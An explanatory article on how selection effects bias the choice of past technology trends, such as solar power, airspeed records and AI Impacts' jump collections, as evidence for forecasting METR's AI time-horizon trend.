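# Selection effects in choosing past technology trends as reference cases for AI

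## How past technology trends are used as evidence about AI

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) often argue from the history of other technologies. Some cite solar power, which for years grew faster than official projections, and expect AI to keep improving at its present pace. Others cite the airspeed record, which climbed for decades and then stopped, and expect AI to stop as well. Each of these is a *reference case*, a single past trend cited as a guide to how AI will progress. People who cite a reference case usually know how it turned out and may have picked it for that reason, which can bias a collection of such cases towards one answer.

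### Exponential trends and S-curves

A quantity follows an exponential trend when it grows or shrinks by a constant percentage per period. If it is growing, it has a fixed doubling time. Its graph is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor.

No real quantity can keep this up for ever. An S-curve, or sigmoid, starts out roughly exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of an epidemic. Total cases multiply while almost everyone is still healthy, and the count flattens once the disease runs out of people to infect. In the logistic curve, the most familiar mathematical version, the growth rate at any moment is

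growth rate = r × (1 − y/K)

where y is the current level, K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate far below the ceiling. When y is 1% of K, growth still runs at 99% of r. The ceiling leaves almost no trace in the data until the curve gets fairly close to it.

Suppose three quantities all start at 1 and all begin by doubling every period. They differ only in their ceilings.

| Periods elapsed | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
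|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 64 | 64 | 60 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 6,210 | 943 |

After six doublings, the quantity that will soon stall and the one that never will differ by about 6%, so an observer whose measurements are off by 10% cannot tell them apart. Eight doubling periods later, they differ by a factor of more than 17.

A long trend can also consist of several S-curves end to end. According to the essay, the airspeed record ran through three or four generations of engine, each improving until it hit its limits and a better one took over. The last reached about 3,500 km/h, and no government or company wanted to pay for a successor. To forecast such a trend, a forecaster needs to know both the ceiling of the current method and whether a new one will arrive in time.

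### The time horizon

The AI trend that people most often extrapolate is the *time horizon*, a measure from the research non-profit METR. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR assembles tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark automatically. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. It then runs an AI model on each task, normally six times, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the task's length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give METR's original curve as

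log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, α measures the model's ability, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = ½ the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2 to the power α/β. The time horizon of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, is about 4 minutes. The data that Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed cover 228 tasks and 26 AI models. For 29% of the tasks there is no usable human timing, so the data use an expert's value instead.

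People easily misread the time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, not to how long a model can work alone; models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. It also doesn't show that a model can do whatever a person does in two hours, because the tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and the human in the comparison is closer to a new hire than to someone who knows the project. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

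Before METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or a little more than threefold growth per year. The pace has since picked up. On 20 November 2026, METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which uses much longer tasks. Most of the human completion times for the new task set are estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth per year.

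METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgment, and they did worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The growth rate is more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

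This procedure doesn't explain why the horizon grows exponentially. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the statistical model doesn't use release dates. METR estimates each horizon separately and plots it against the release date, and the points happen to fall near a straight line on a logarithmic scale. METR tested alternatives on models released up to March 2025 and found that exponential growth fitted much better than linear or hyperbolic growth. It rejects a logistic curve because it sees no slowdown, and adds that when only the left side of such a curve is fitted, small changes in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. That is a good reason not to announce a ceiling, but not a reason to rule one out, since the table above shows that a nearby ceiling has little effect on the early points. Extending the line therefore requires evidence from outside the plot, which can come from a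 model of what drives AI progress, such as spending on data centres, or from the record of other trends.

### Two inferences from past trends

One argument is that other exponential trends continued after observers expected them to flatten, so the AI trend will probably continue too. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* makes roughly this argument, though more carefully, and includes solar power among its cases. Comparisons with Moore's law, the decades-long doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, can suggest the same conclusion. Nguyen and Fithian note that the *New York Times* has compared METR's plot to Moore's law.

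The other inference is that if experts underestimated solar power year after year, and AI forecasters have lately been too low as well, AI forecasters should raise their numbers now. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) describes one forecaster doing this. In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, allowed for a possible speed-up and forecast a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. In February a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was measured at around 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval was very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours in at least some attempts. In March Cotra raised her year-end forecast to more than 100 hours.

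Cotra had new measurements, which are a better reason to revise a forecast than simply having been wrong. The November figure of a work week, or about 40 hours, was still well above her January median and well below her March guess. The comparison is rough, because the task set had changed and six weeks of the year remained. But a forecaster who has been too low can correct too far, and knowing that a forecast was too low is not enough to determine how much to raise the next one.

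The two inferences need different evidence. We can judge whether the AI trend will continue by looking at how often similar trends continued, but judging whether AI forecasters should raise their forecasts requires knowing whether forecasters who guessed too low kept doing so. A trend can beat every forecast for ten years and then stop, or it can continue for decades while its forecasters overcorrect and start guessing too high.

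### How cases get picked

A *reference class* is a set of past cases, defined by a stated rule, whose outcome frequencies people use to judge a new case. One example is every technology whose unit cost someone recorded for at least twenty years. The rule lets other people check which cases belong and count how they ended. A handful of cases chosen without a rule is not a reference class, even if each case is apt. Having a rule doesn't guarantee that the class suits the question. AI progress could be grouped with computing technologies, industrial products that got cheaper, or test scores, and trends may last longer in one of these groups than in another.

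A *selection effect* is a distortion that arises when the way someone picks cases is related to how those cases turned out. Whether it does harm depends on the question. When METR moved to its larger task set in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, leaving some out because they had been far behind the best models of their day. This selection by performance hardly matters for a line that follows the best model at each date, but it would badly mislead someone who wanted the average progress of all models.

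*Survivorship bias* is the selection effect that arises when failures drop out of the record. For example, if makers abandon a type of battery after four years, it leaves only four years of prices, so a researcher who collects price series of twenty years or more will miss it. The researcher will find only technologies that customers kept buying, and customers keep buying a technology in large part because its price falls.

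Fame is one of the three main reasons past trends are used in arguments about AI. Moore's law has a name because the doubling went on for so long, and a similar trend that faded in its third year would not have been given one. Famous trends are therefore mostly ones that continued, though there are exceptions. A record that climbs steeply and then stops is also memorable, and the airspeed record is cited in the AI debate because it stopped.

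The availability of data also affects which technologies are chosen. To establish a trend, somebody has to measure a technology in the same way for years, and people seldom do this for products that nobody wants. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, criticises a similar bias in AI research, where benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a machine can mark them.

Authors can also select cases by their outcome. An author who wants to show that people call the end of trends too early will look for trends where this happened. That excludes any trend whose doubters were right, even if it is famous and has excellent data. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* openly presents its cases as a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". A sceptic who collects only trends that stopped makes the opposite selection. Selecting for fame or good data still includes some trends of both types,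 but selecting for outcome can exclude one type completely, so its effect on the arithmetic differs in kind and not only in degree.

### The odds in a list and the true odds

Take a large group of trends and fix a test for "continued", for example that a trend kept roughly its old pace for another ten years. Let p be the share that continued. Let c be the chance that a continuing trend gets onto some list, and s the chance that a stopping trend does. Out of N trends, the list will on average hold N × p × c that continued and N × (1 − p) × s that stopped. Dividing one by the other gives

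odds in the list = p/(1 − p) × c/s

The odds are the number of trends that continued for each one that stopped. The true odds are p/(1 − p), and the *selection ratio*, c/s, is how many times more likely a continuing trend is to make the list than one that stopped. The odds in the list equal the true odds times the selection ratio. This is the odds form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence.

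Suppose that 50 of 100 technology trends continued and 50 stopped, and that 40% of those that continued became famous, compared with 10% of those that stopped. Then 20 of the famous trends continued and 5 stopped. Someone who knows only the famous trends would see that 80% continued, although only half of all the trends did. Making fame rarer for both groups by the same factor wouldn't change this bias. If the chances were 4% and 1%, the list of famous trends would be a tenth as long, but we would still expect it to have four trends that continued for every one that stopped.

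We can also reverse the formula, dividing the odds in the list by the selection ratio to get the true odds. The table shows this calculation for a list in which 80% of the trends continued.

| Selection ratio | True odds | True share that continued |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 2 to 5 | 29% |
| 40 | 1 to 10 | 9% |

If the selection ratio could be anything, the true share could be anything between zero and 100%, so the list provides no evidence about frequency. A longer list would not help, because even a thousand famous trends would only make the 80% figure more precise, and the ratio would still be unknown.

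A list in which every trend continued looks like stronger evidence than a mixed list but is often weaker. If the author included only trends that continued, s is zero, and the list would look the same whether 5% or 95% of all trends continued. A short unanimous list can also easily arise without a deliberate search. In the example above, 80% of famous trends continued but only half of all trends did, so three famous trends drawn at random would all have continued about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 51%).

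Even partial knowledge of the ratio is useful. If there were reason to put it between 2 and 10, a list in which 80% of trends continued would imply a true share between 29% and 67%. That range is wide, but it excludes both "nearly all" and "hardly any". Researchers can look for such bounds in the *inclusion rule*, the stated or unstated test that a trend had to pass to enter a collection.

The AI trend in METR's plot is itself famous, which is some reason to compare it with other famous trends. But it is famous while still under way, before anyone knows how it will end, so it should be compared with trends that were famous at a similar stage, including those that fizzled soon afterwards and that few people now remember. A list of trends that are famous today mixes these with trends that became famous later because they continued. To build a fairer list, a researcher would have to choose trends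 from old forecasts and newspapers without considering what happened next.

### What a hand-picked case can prove

An existence claim says that something happens at least sometimes. One sound case is enough to prove it, no matter how the author found the case. Solar power shows that trends sometimes outlast predictions of their end, and the airspeed record shows that a steep climb can end and not resume. So neither the saying that "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids" nor a straight line on METR's plot settles whether AI will level off soon. The two existence claims are compatible, so people can trade such cases indefinitely without getting any closer to a probability.

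A frequency claim states how often something happens, for example that most trends like this one continue, or that this one has an 80% chance of lasting until 2030. Supporting one requires the number of comparable trends, including those that stopped, which a hand-picked list doesn't show. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* mostly keeps frequency claims separate from existence claims, which state only that something has happened at least once. It makes an existence claim when it says of exponentials, "Sometimes they stay exponential for much longer than that!" To estimate how much longer the AI trend will last, it uses the *Lindy rule* rather than past cases. The rule assumes that a process we don't understand will, at the median, last as long again as it has lasted so far. Counting from 2019, that gives AI about another seven years. This estimate depends only on the age of the AI trend, so it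 would be the same if solar power had stalled in 2010.

The advice to raise AI forecasts depends on how often forecasters who were too low are too low again. The solar projections and Cotra's January numbers show only that capable people can be too low, even repeatedly. Estimating the frequency would require counting the forecasters who were too low again alongside those who were too low, raised their numbers and overshot.

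## A 2026 list of trends that outlasted predictions of their end

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, published *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* in May 2026. In it, he replies to people who respond to every chart of AI progress by saying that exponentials turn into S-curves. Alexander agrees that they do and disputes only the timing. His evidence is a ranked list of three cases in which someone predicted the levelling-off too early.

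### What got onto the list

The United Nations' birth rate projections are third on the list. In several countries the birth rate has been falling steadily, and each new UN projection shows the decline slowing from about the date of publication, but the rate then keeps falling as before. Alexander acknowledges that South Korea's decline may have ended in 2025, while those of Colombia and Chile continue.

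The runner-up is solar power. A chart by A. E. Hoekstra compares actual installations with successive official projections labelled "WEO". (The essay expands this as World Energy Organization, but the letters stand for *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's yearly report.) The projections repeatedly showed the growth in installations levelling off, but it didn't. First place goes to a paper in which a team from the Wharton business school fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons shortly before a new model arrived.

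The list includes only trends that continued past their predicted end, so it excludes any country whose birth rate stopped falling when the UN said it would. It therefore cannot be used to estimate how often the UN, or anyone else, correctly predicts when a trend will end.

The list also holds fewer independent cases than its charts suggest. Twenty projections of the same curve, all made by one office using the same method, are closer to one mistake than to twenty. One entry is the AI trend itself. METR's plot shows that this trend did not flatten in early 2026, but it can't also serve as an outside precedent for AI. The remaining cases are birth rates and solar power, whose trends outlasted the predictions, and the airspeed record, which Alexander himself brings up as a trend that stopped.

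Alexander thinks people could have foreseen that the airspeed record would stop rising. An engineer could have worked out where ramjets reach their limit, and an economist could have seen that no country would pay for what came next. He may be right, but he names nobody who did foresee it. The right argument for a plateau is easy to find fifty years into it, just as it is easy to see that a solar projection was wrong after the panels have been installed.

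Hand-picking cases doesn't weaken the essay's claim that some trends outlast predictions of their end. But the two outside cases were chosen because experts had predicted a bend too early, so they can't show that such predictions are usually premature, though a reader could easily come away with that idea.

### The Wharton paper

The winning entry deserves a closer look than Alexander gives it, because its argument is better than its forecast. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint dated 9 February, took METR's horizons for 15 models that had each been among the best of their day. The earliest was GPT-2, from February 2019, and the latest GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from 19 November 2025. METR had reported that an S-curve fitted to its data would not turn until far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted one themselves:

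h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and the two δs set how steep the curve is and when it rises. The curve's inflection point is when it grows fastest in absolute terms, after which each month adds less than the month before. They put it at 6 June 2025, eight months in the past.

Much of the disagreement with METR comes from how each side counts errors. METR fits a line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 50% error counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. A 50% error is then 2 minutes for GPT-4, whose horizon is about 4 minutes, and more than an hour for GPT-5, whose horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes. After squaring, the GPT-5 error counts about 1,200 times as much.

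So the last few models almost entirely determine the fit. On a linear axis, the horizons from September 2024 to November 2025 rise in a nearly straight line, as Ge and colleagues note. An S-curve is straightest around its inflection point, and the fitted inflection point falls in that period, as expected, a little after the middle.

They did not rest their case on this one curve. Their main model separates two sources of progress. Base ability comes from larger models and more or better data. Reasoning ability comes from training a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers, which OpenAI's o1 introduced in late 2024. The model multiplies them:

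h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Each ability follows its own S-curve, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. On this account, growth in base ability was already slowing when reasoning arrived, and the trend METR sees as one exponential is two overlapping S-curves. In the fit, base ability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning reaches its own on 6 June 2026. The resulting projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

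Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about models of this kind, for the product of k S-curves with equal steepness and evenly spaced inflection points. The logarithm of the product is the sum of the curves' logarithms, each of which grows at a constant rate until its curve's inflection point and hardly at all afterwards. The product's growth rate is therefore roughly proportional to the number of curves that have not yet reached their inflection points. With four curves, it falls from 4 units to 3, 2, 1 and then zero.

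Growth in METR's data had been speeding up. METR put the doubling time at about 197 days over the whole period since 2019 but 131 days since 2023. A product of S-curves can speed up like that only if a steeper component joins late, which the fitted model allows but the theorem leaves out. Neither can be used to predict whether another component will join after reasoning. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this. In their model, progress flattens without a new breakthrough, and they leave the odds of one to experts in the field.

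The case for the S-curves over the exponential rests on how closely each curve passes the 15 points:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 |

The curves were fitted by different criteria, so these errors don't rank their shapes fairly. The single S-curve was fitted by minimising this same error, METR's line by minimising the error in logarithms, and the two-part models by maximising the likelihood of the success rates on individual tasks. The effect is large in the bottom row, where the two-part exponential has eight times the error of METR's line, even though it can approximate a plain exponential with γ₂ close to zero.

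Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They add that they tested every curve on the points used to fit it, and that their model has more parameters than METR's. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aim to expose the fragility of existing forecasts. In their abstract, however, they make the stronger claim that the data do not support exponential growth even in the short term. Alexander's essay presents the S-curve as the team's prediction, which is fair to the abstract but not to the limitations section.

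### How later models compared with the curve

The single S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so doubling its value there gives an estimate of the ceiling. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released that July. Interpolating between them gives about 1 hour 43 minutes at the inflection point on 6 June, so the ceiling is a little under three and a half hours.

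At least two models had passed that before the preprint appeared. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its plot on 19 December 2025, at nearly five hours, and GPT-5.2 on 4 February 2026, at about six hours according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to more than twenty, so that result alone could not refute the curve. The score of Claude Opus 4.6, which METR published on 20 February, eleven days after the date on the preprint, was harder to reconcile with the curve. The corrected figure, about 12 hours, led Cotra to raise her forecast.

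After METR changed its task set in January, Understanding AI gives GPT-5 a horizon of 3 hours, about a third more than its original score. Raising the curve's ceiling by a third as well brings it to roughly four and a half hours, still below the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, at 5.3 hours. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human timings could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But such an error would shift the old models' horizons, and therefore the ceiling, along with the horizon of Opus 4.6, so the ceiling would still be too low.

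The two-part model took longer to test. Until July its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential, so the jump to 12 hours, which was also above the earlier trend line, was evidence against both. By a rough calculation, the model's ceiling is around 14 hours. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5 gives about 7 hours at the beginning of July 2026. Reasoning is at half its maximum at its inflection point in June, so it can at most double the total from there, provided that base ability has levelled off. The work week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra in November is nearly three times the ceiling, although on a new task set with mostly estimated human times.

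Both S-curves were too low, as S-curves fitted before the bend tend to be. The plain exponential was also too low, though by a smaller margin, so this case doesn't show that extrapolating a straight line is accurate. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, about half of what the models had reached in November.

Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models crossed the easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1, which reached about 40 minutes, in December 2024. Some of the speed-up in those years may owe more to measuring progress by task length than to improvements in the models, but this doesn't apply to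 the growth since then.

Lewis (2026) takes the objection further in *General capability*. We need a scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius is the same amount of warming, before we can call progress exponential or say that it has hit a wall. AI capability has no such scale, so a trend could be exponential on one reasonable measure and flat on another.

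The choice of tasks also matters in practice. Naam compares estimates of METR's measure, derived from models' benchmark scores, with what OpenAI and Google report about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The Wharton curve still failed, because it was about METR's tasks, but this gap limits what its failure proves about AI in ordinary use.

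Even on METR's tasks, the trend could continue only if someone kept adding longer ones. In May 2026, METR warned that its task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If it had not built longer tasks, its plot might well have flattened that summer because no tasks were hard enough for models to fail.

### The Lindy argument

Past trends that outlasted predictions of their end do not show how long the AI trend will last. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends estimating this by understanding the underlying process, as epidemiologists do with an outbreak. Forecasters understand some of the process behind AI progress, such as the cost of data centres, but very little of the rest, such as why larger models keep getting better. Alexander offers the Lindy rule as a fallback for readers who distrust every model of AI progress.

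He motivates it with an example of two geysers. According to their signs, one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other ten minutes ago. Someone who knows nothing else about geysers should expect the second to erupt within the hour and the first not to, because it would be a strange coincidence to arrive in the last hour of a 100,000-year wait.

The mathematics is short. Let t be the age of a trend and T its total lifespan, which we don't know. If we come upon it at a random moment, the fraction t/T is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least s more years if T is greater than t + s, which is the same as t/T being less than t/(t + s). For a fraction that is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, this has the probability

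chance of lasting s more years = t/(t + s)

The ten-minute geyser has a 60/70, or 86%, chance of erupting in the next hour. The other geyser's chance is less than one in 800 million. Alexander counts the AI trend from 2019, so t is 7, and the chance that it lasts another two years is 7/9, or 78%. He gives the remaining 22% as the chance that it ends within two years.

| Further years | Chance that the trend has ended by then |
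|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 21 | 75% |
| 63 | 90% |
| 693 | 99% |

The median remaining life is seven years, but the mean is infinite. The mean is the sum of the chances of surviving to each future moment, and these chances shrink too slowly for the sum to be finite. If we count only the next S years, the sum is 7 × ln((7 + S)/7). That comes to about 19 years for a limit of 100 years, 35 for a limit of 1,000, and 83 for a limit of a million. Each tenfold increase in the limit adds about 16 years.

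So Alexander's claim that the trend should continue for seven more years "on average" is true only of the median. He assumes a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of survival is t/(t + s) raised to some power, and the geyser argument fixes that power at 1. For the mean to be seven years, the power would have to be 2. The median would then be just 2.9 years, and the chance of the trend ending within two years would be 40% instead of his 22%.

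The longest durations in the distribution are also impossible for an exponential trend. The table gives a 10% chance that the trend lasts more than 63 further years. At one doubling every seven months, that is 108 doublings, which would multiply the time horizon by about 3 × 10³² and yield tasks vastly longer than the age of the universe. Excluding such durations has little effect on the near-term probabilities. If we rule out anything beyond 21 more years, the chance that the trend ends within two years rises from 22% to 30%.

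The starting date matters more, because Alexander's geyser reasoning counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and the AI trend changed shape recently. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 analysis of METR's January revision, reports that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since.

| Trend counted from | Age in May 2026 | Median further life | Chance of ending within two years |
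|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, which Alexander also mentions | 9 years | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 7 years | 22% |
| Start of 2024 | 2⅓ years | 2⅓ years | 46% |

The last row concerns the current fast pace, which could also end by getting faster. Someone can reasonably count from 2019 to judge whether AI will keep improving at all, but not to extend the tenfold line, which has nearly even odds of breaking by May 2028.

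The reasoning also assumes that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. Nobody was watching this trend in 2019. METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 and calculated the earlier points retrospectively, when models had become good enough to justify the effort. If people tend to notice a trend only in the second half of its life, t/T lies between ½ and 1. The same reasoning then gives a median of 2⅓ more years and a 44% chance that the trend ends within two. If they notice it in the first half, the trend will last at least seven more years, with a median of 21. We can't tell from METR's plot which case applies.

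One could check the rule against history by picking random dates in the lives of many trends and counting how often a trend lasted at least as long after the date as it had before it. This wouldn't work with trends that somebody chose because of how they ended.

A forecast based on how AI development works can differ a good deal from the black-box one. *METR Time Horizons* expected the pace to fall back in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and predicted that the boost would fade once this training took up a sizable share of computing budgets. By November 2026 the pace was still about tenfold a year, but the forecast could still come true by the end of 2027. Unlike the Lindy rule, it at least gives readers something to watch, which is reinforcement learning's share of computing budgets.

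Alexander ends by arguing that the burden of proof is on people who say AI will never reach some alarming level. He says they should either produce a model of AI progress or explain why they don't accept the Lindy default. This demand doesn't depend on his three cases, so the objection that he hand-picked them doesn't weaken it. It applies equally to people who say AI will reach that level by a given date. Under the Lindy rule, the trend has a 60% chance of lasting to the end of 2030 if we count from 2019, and the current pace has a 34% chance if we count from 2024.

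### Has "the curve will continue" done well?

Alexander's list belongs to a wider argument, which participants in one online discussion of AI forecasting debated at length. The discussion opened with the claim that people who extend a rising curve without knowing why it rises have done well, and not by luck. Typically, someone credits the rise to a particular driver, and critics correctly reply that this driver has limits. Then something new takes over and the curve continues. The critics go wrong because existing obstacles are concrete and easy to list, but nobody can foresee the inventions that will overcome them.

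The defenders of extrapolation use almost the same model as Ge and colleagues, in which progress is a series of S-curves, but they reach the opposite conclusion. Ge and colleagues end the series at the last curve they can see, while the defenders expect another to follow.

One critic asked why each new S-curve should begin exactly when the previous one levels off. A chain of S-curves can include flat stretches of any length, and AI research went through long "winters" in the 1970s and 1980s. Another participant answered that the winters hardly show in a graph of computer chess performance. Both can be right, since funding and enthusiasm may collapse while a particular measure keeps improving. But then whether extrapolation seems to have worked depends on which measure we pick, and the person picking it usually knows how it turned out.

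The most useful contribution came from a participant who asked which class of trends extrapolation has predicted well, and how well. The participant gave Spain as an example. An observer in 2009 who extrapolated the Spanish economy's past growth would have been badly wrong about the next ten years. The economy took much of that decade to return to its size before the financial crisis.

One participant cited world population as an exponential that we have good reasons not to extend. Another objected that predictions of an end to population growth have a notoriously bad record. The reply was that the growth rate peaked about sixty years ago, and that the world has since added people at a nearly constant pace of about a billion every twelve years.

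Adding a billion people every twelve years is growth of about 2.1% a year when the population is 4 billion and 1% when it is 8 billion. A forecaster who extended the 2.1% rate from the mid-1970s would have expected about 11 billion people fifty years later, but there were about 8 billion. Exponential growth had ended even though the population was still adding as many people a year as ever and had hit no visible limit. Population therefore counts as a trend that continued if the criterion is growth, but not if it is exponential growth, and anyone tallying past trends has to choose the criterion before counting.

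The examples of Spain and world population are as hand-picked as those of solar power and birth rates. They do show that not every kind of curve reliably continues, but the defender of extrapolation never claimed otherwise. The defender asked only that forecasters give some weight to the curve continuing. The critics agreed, but disagreed with the defender about how much weight to give it.

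## AI Impacts' collections of sudden jumps and long plateaus

The airspeed record is one of several famous trends that climbed steeply and then stopped. Apollo 13's record for distance from Earth stood from 1970 to 2026, and the land speed record has stood since 1997. All three records grew fastest in the last decade or two before they stalled. Sceptics of continued AI progress can therefore argue that a recent speed-up, like the one in METR's data, does not make a stop less likely.

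According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, the record rose by about 16 mph a year until 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, broke it. The rate then jumped to 129 mph a year, but the last record in the series dates from 1976. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*, the record's growth rate rose from 1.8 to 164 mph a year when jet cars took over in the mid-1960s, but the record hardly changed for 27 years from 1970. The greatest distance of any person from Earth grew more than a thousandfold between 1961 and 1970, doubling every ten and a half months on average.

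The two speed records were not exponential trends, though. A gain of 16 mph a year is 16% growth at 100 mph but 2% at 800 mph, so the airspeed record's percentage growth had been falling for decades before 1956. People also pick these records because of how they ended, just as Alexander picked his cases.

Academic sceptics tend to use different historical evidence. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide the AI debate into "transformationalists" and sceptics and examine what each side assumes about the past. The sceptical evidence they discuss includes S-curves fitted to long-run trends and a finding that research productivity halves about every 13 years. They don't endorse the S-curves, and point out that Theodore Modis, who has probably fitted more of them than anyone, expected in 2005 that internet use would level off at around 72%. It is now about 92% in the United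 States. On the other side, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated the doubling of coal extraction and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

Fisher and Severini conclude that the two camps disagree more about philosophy of history than about facts. That may be true of the very long run, but people can count how often measured trends jump or stall, provided they have a collection with a known inclusion rule.

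### The search for jumps

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, has published two such collections. The first, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), covers earlier technologies that might have suddenly jumped ahead of their trends. The group began it to find out whether AI might do the same.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the researchers collected cases. They gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, talking to people and offering a bounty, and found others by searching Google Images for graphs showing abrupt changes. They then looked for relevant measures with usable data, but left around fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished. A trend therefore usually entered the collection only if someone suspected a jump and someone had kept records.

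The researchers measured each jump in years of earlier progress:

jump = (new value − previous value) / past gain per year − years elapsed

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If a new invention raises it to 800 now, that is 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, a jump of 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses logarithms. AI Impacts called a jump *large* if it was at least 100 years, and *robust* if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend.

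How far ahead of its time a technology appears can depend heavily on the assumed trend. The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Data on ships in general were missing, so British warships were used instead. Compared with a linear or exponential trend in their size, the Great Eastern was about 400 years early. But the warships had been growing along a hyperbola, a curve that approaches infinity at a finite date, and on that trend the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early.

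Grace (2020) counts 37 trends in *Discontinuous progress in history*, while the project's main page counts 38. Both report ten events that caused large, robust jumps.

| Event | Year | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
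| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of any man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
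| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Some of these jumps reflect the measure used as much as the invention. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before 1919, but their speed didn't count towards a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. Those years of improvement then appeared in the data as a single jump.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contain at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts describes its figures as at best a loose upper bound for similar trends, because the researchers were looking for jumps. They wanted to learn how easily they could find large ones and under what circumstances, and did not try to estimate how often jumps occur in technology in general.

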